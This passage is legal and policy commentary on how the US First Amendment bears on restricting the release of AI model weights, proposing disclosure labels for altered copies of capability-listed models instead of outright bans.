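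In the United States, rules on distribution also raise a First Amendment problem. The amendment protects speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, where the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still classify restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. That would mean narrow criteria, a quick decision and a prompt appeal to a court.

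A legislature could lower the legal risk by requiring anyone who publishes an altered copy of a listed model to name the original and state the change, instead of banning the copy. A court might still object to forcing hobbyists to speak, but a factual label is much easier to defend than a ban. The list should depend on tested abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, because a threshold based on computing power alone would miss smaller models as they improve. A government body would have to update the list often and remove models once ordinary ones could do the same things.
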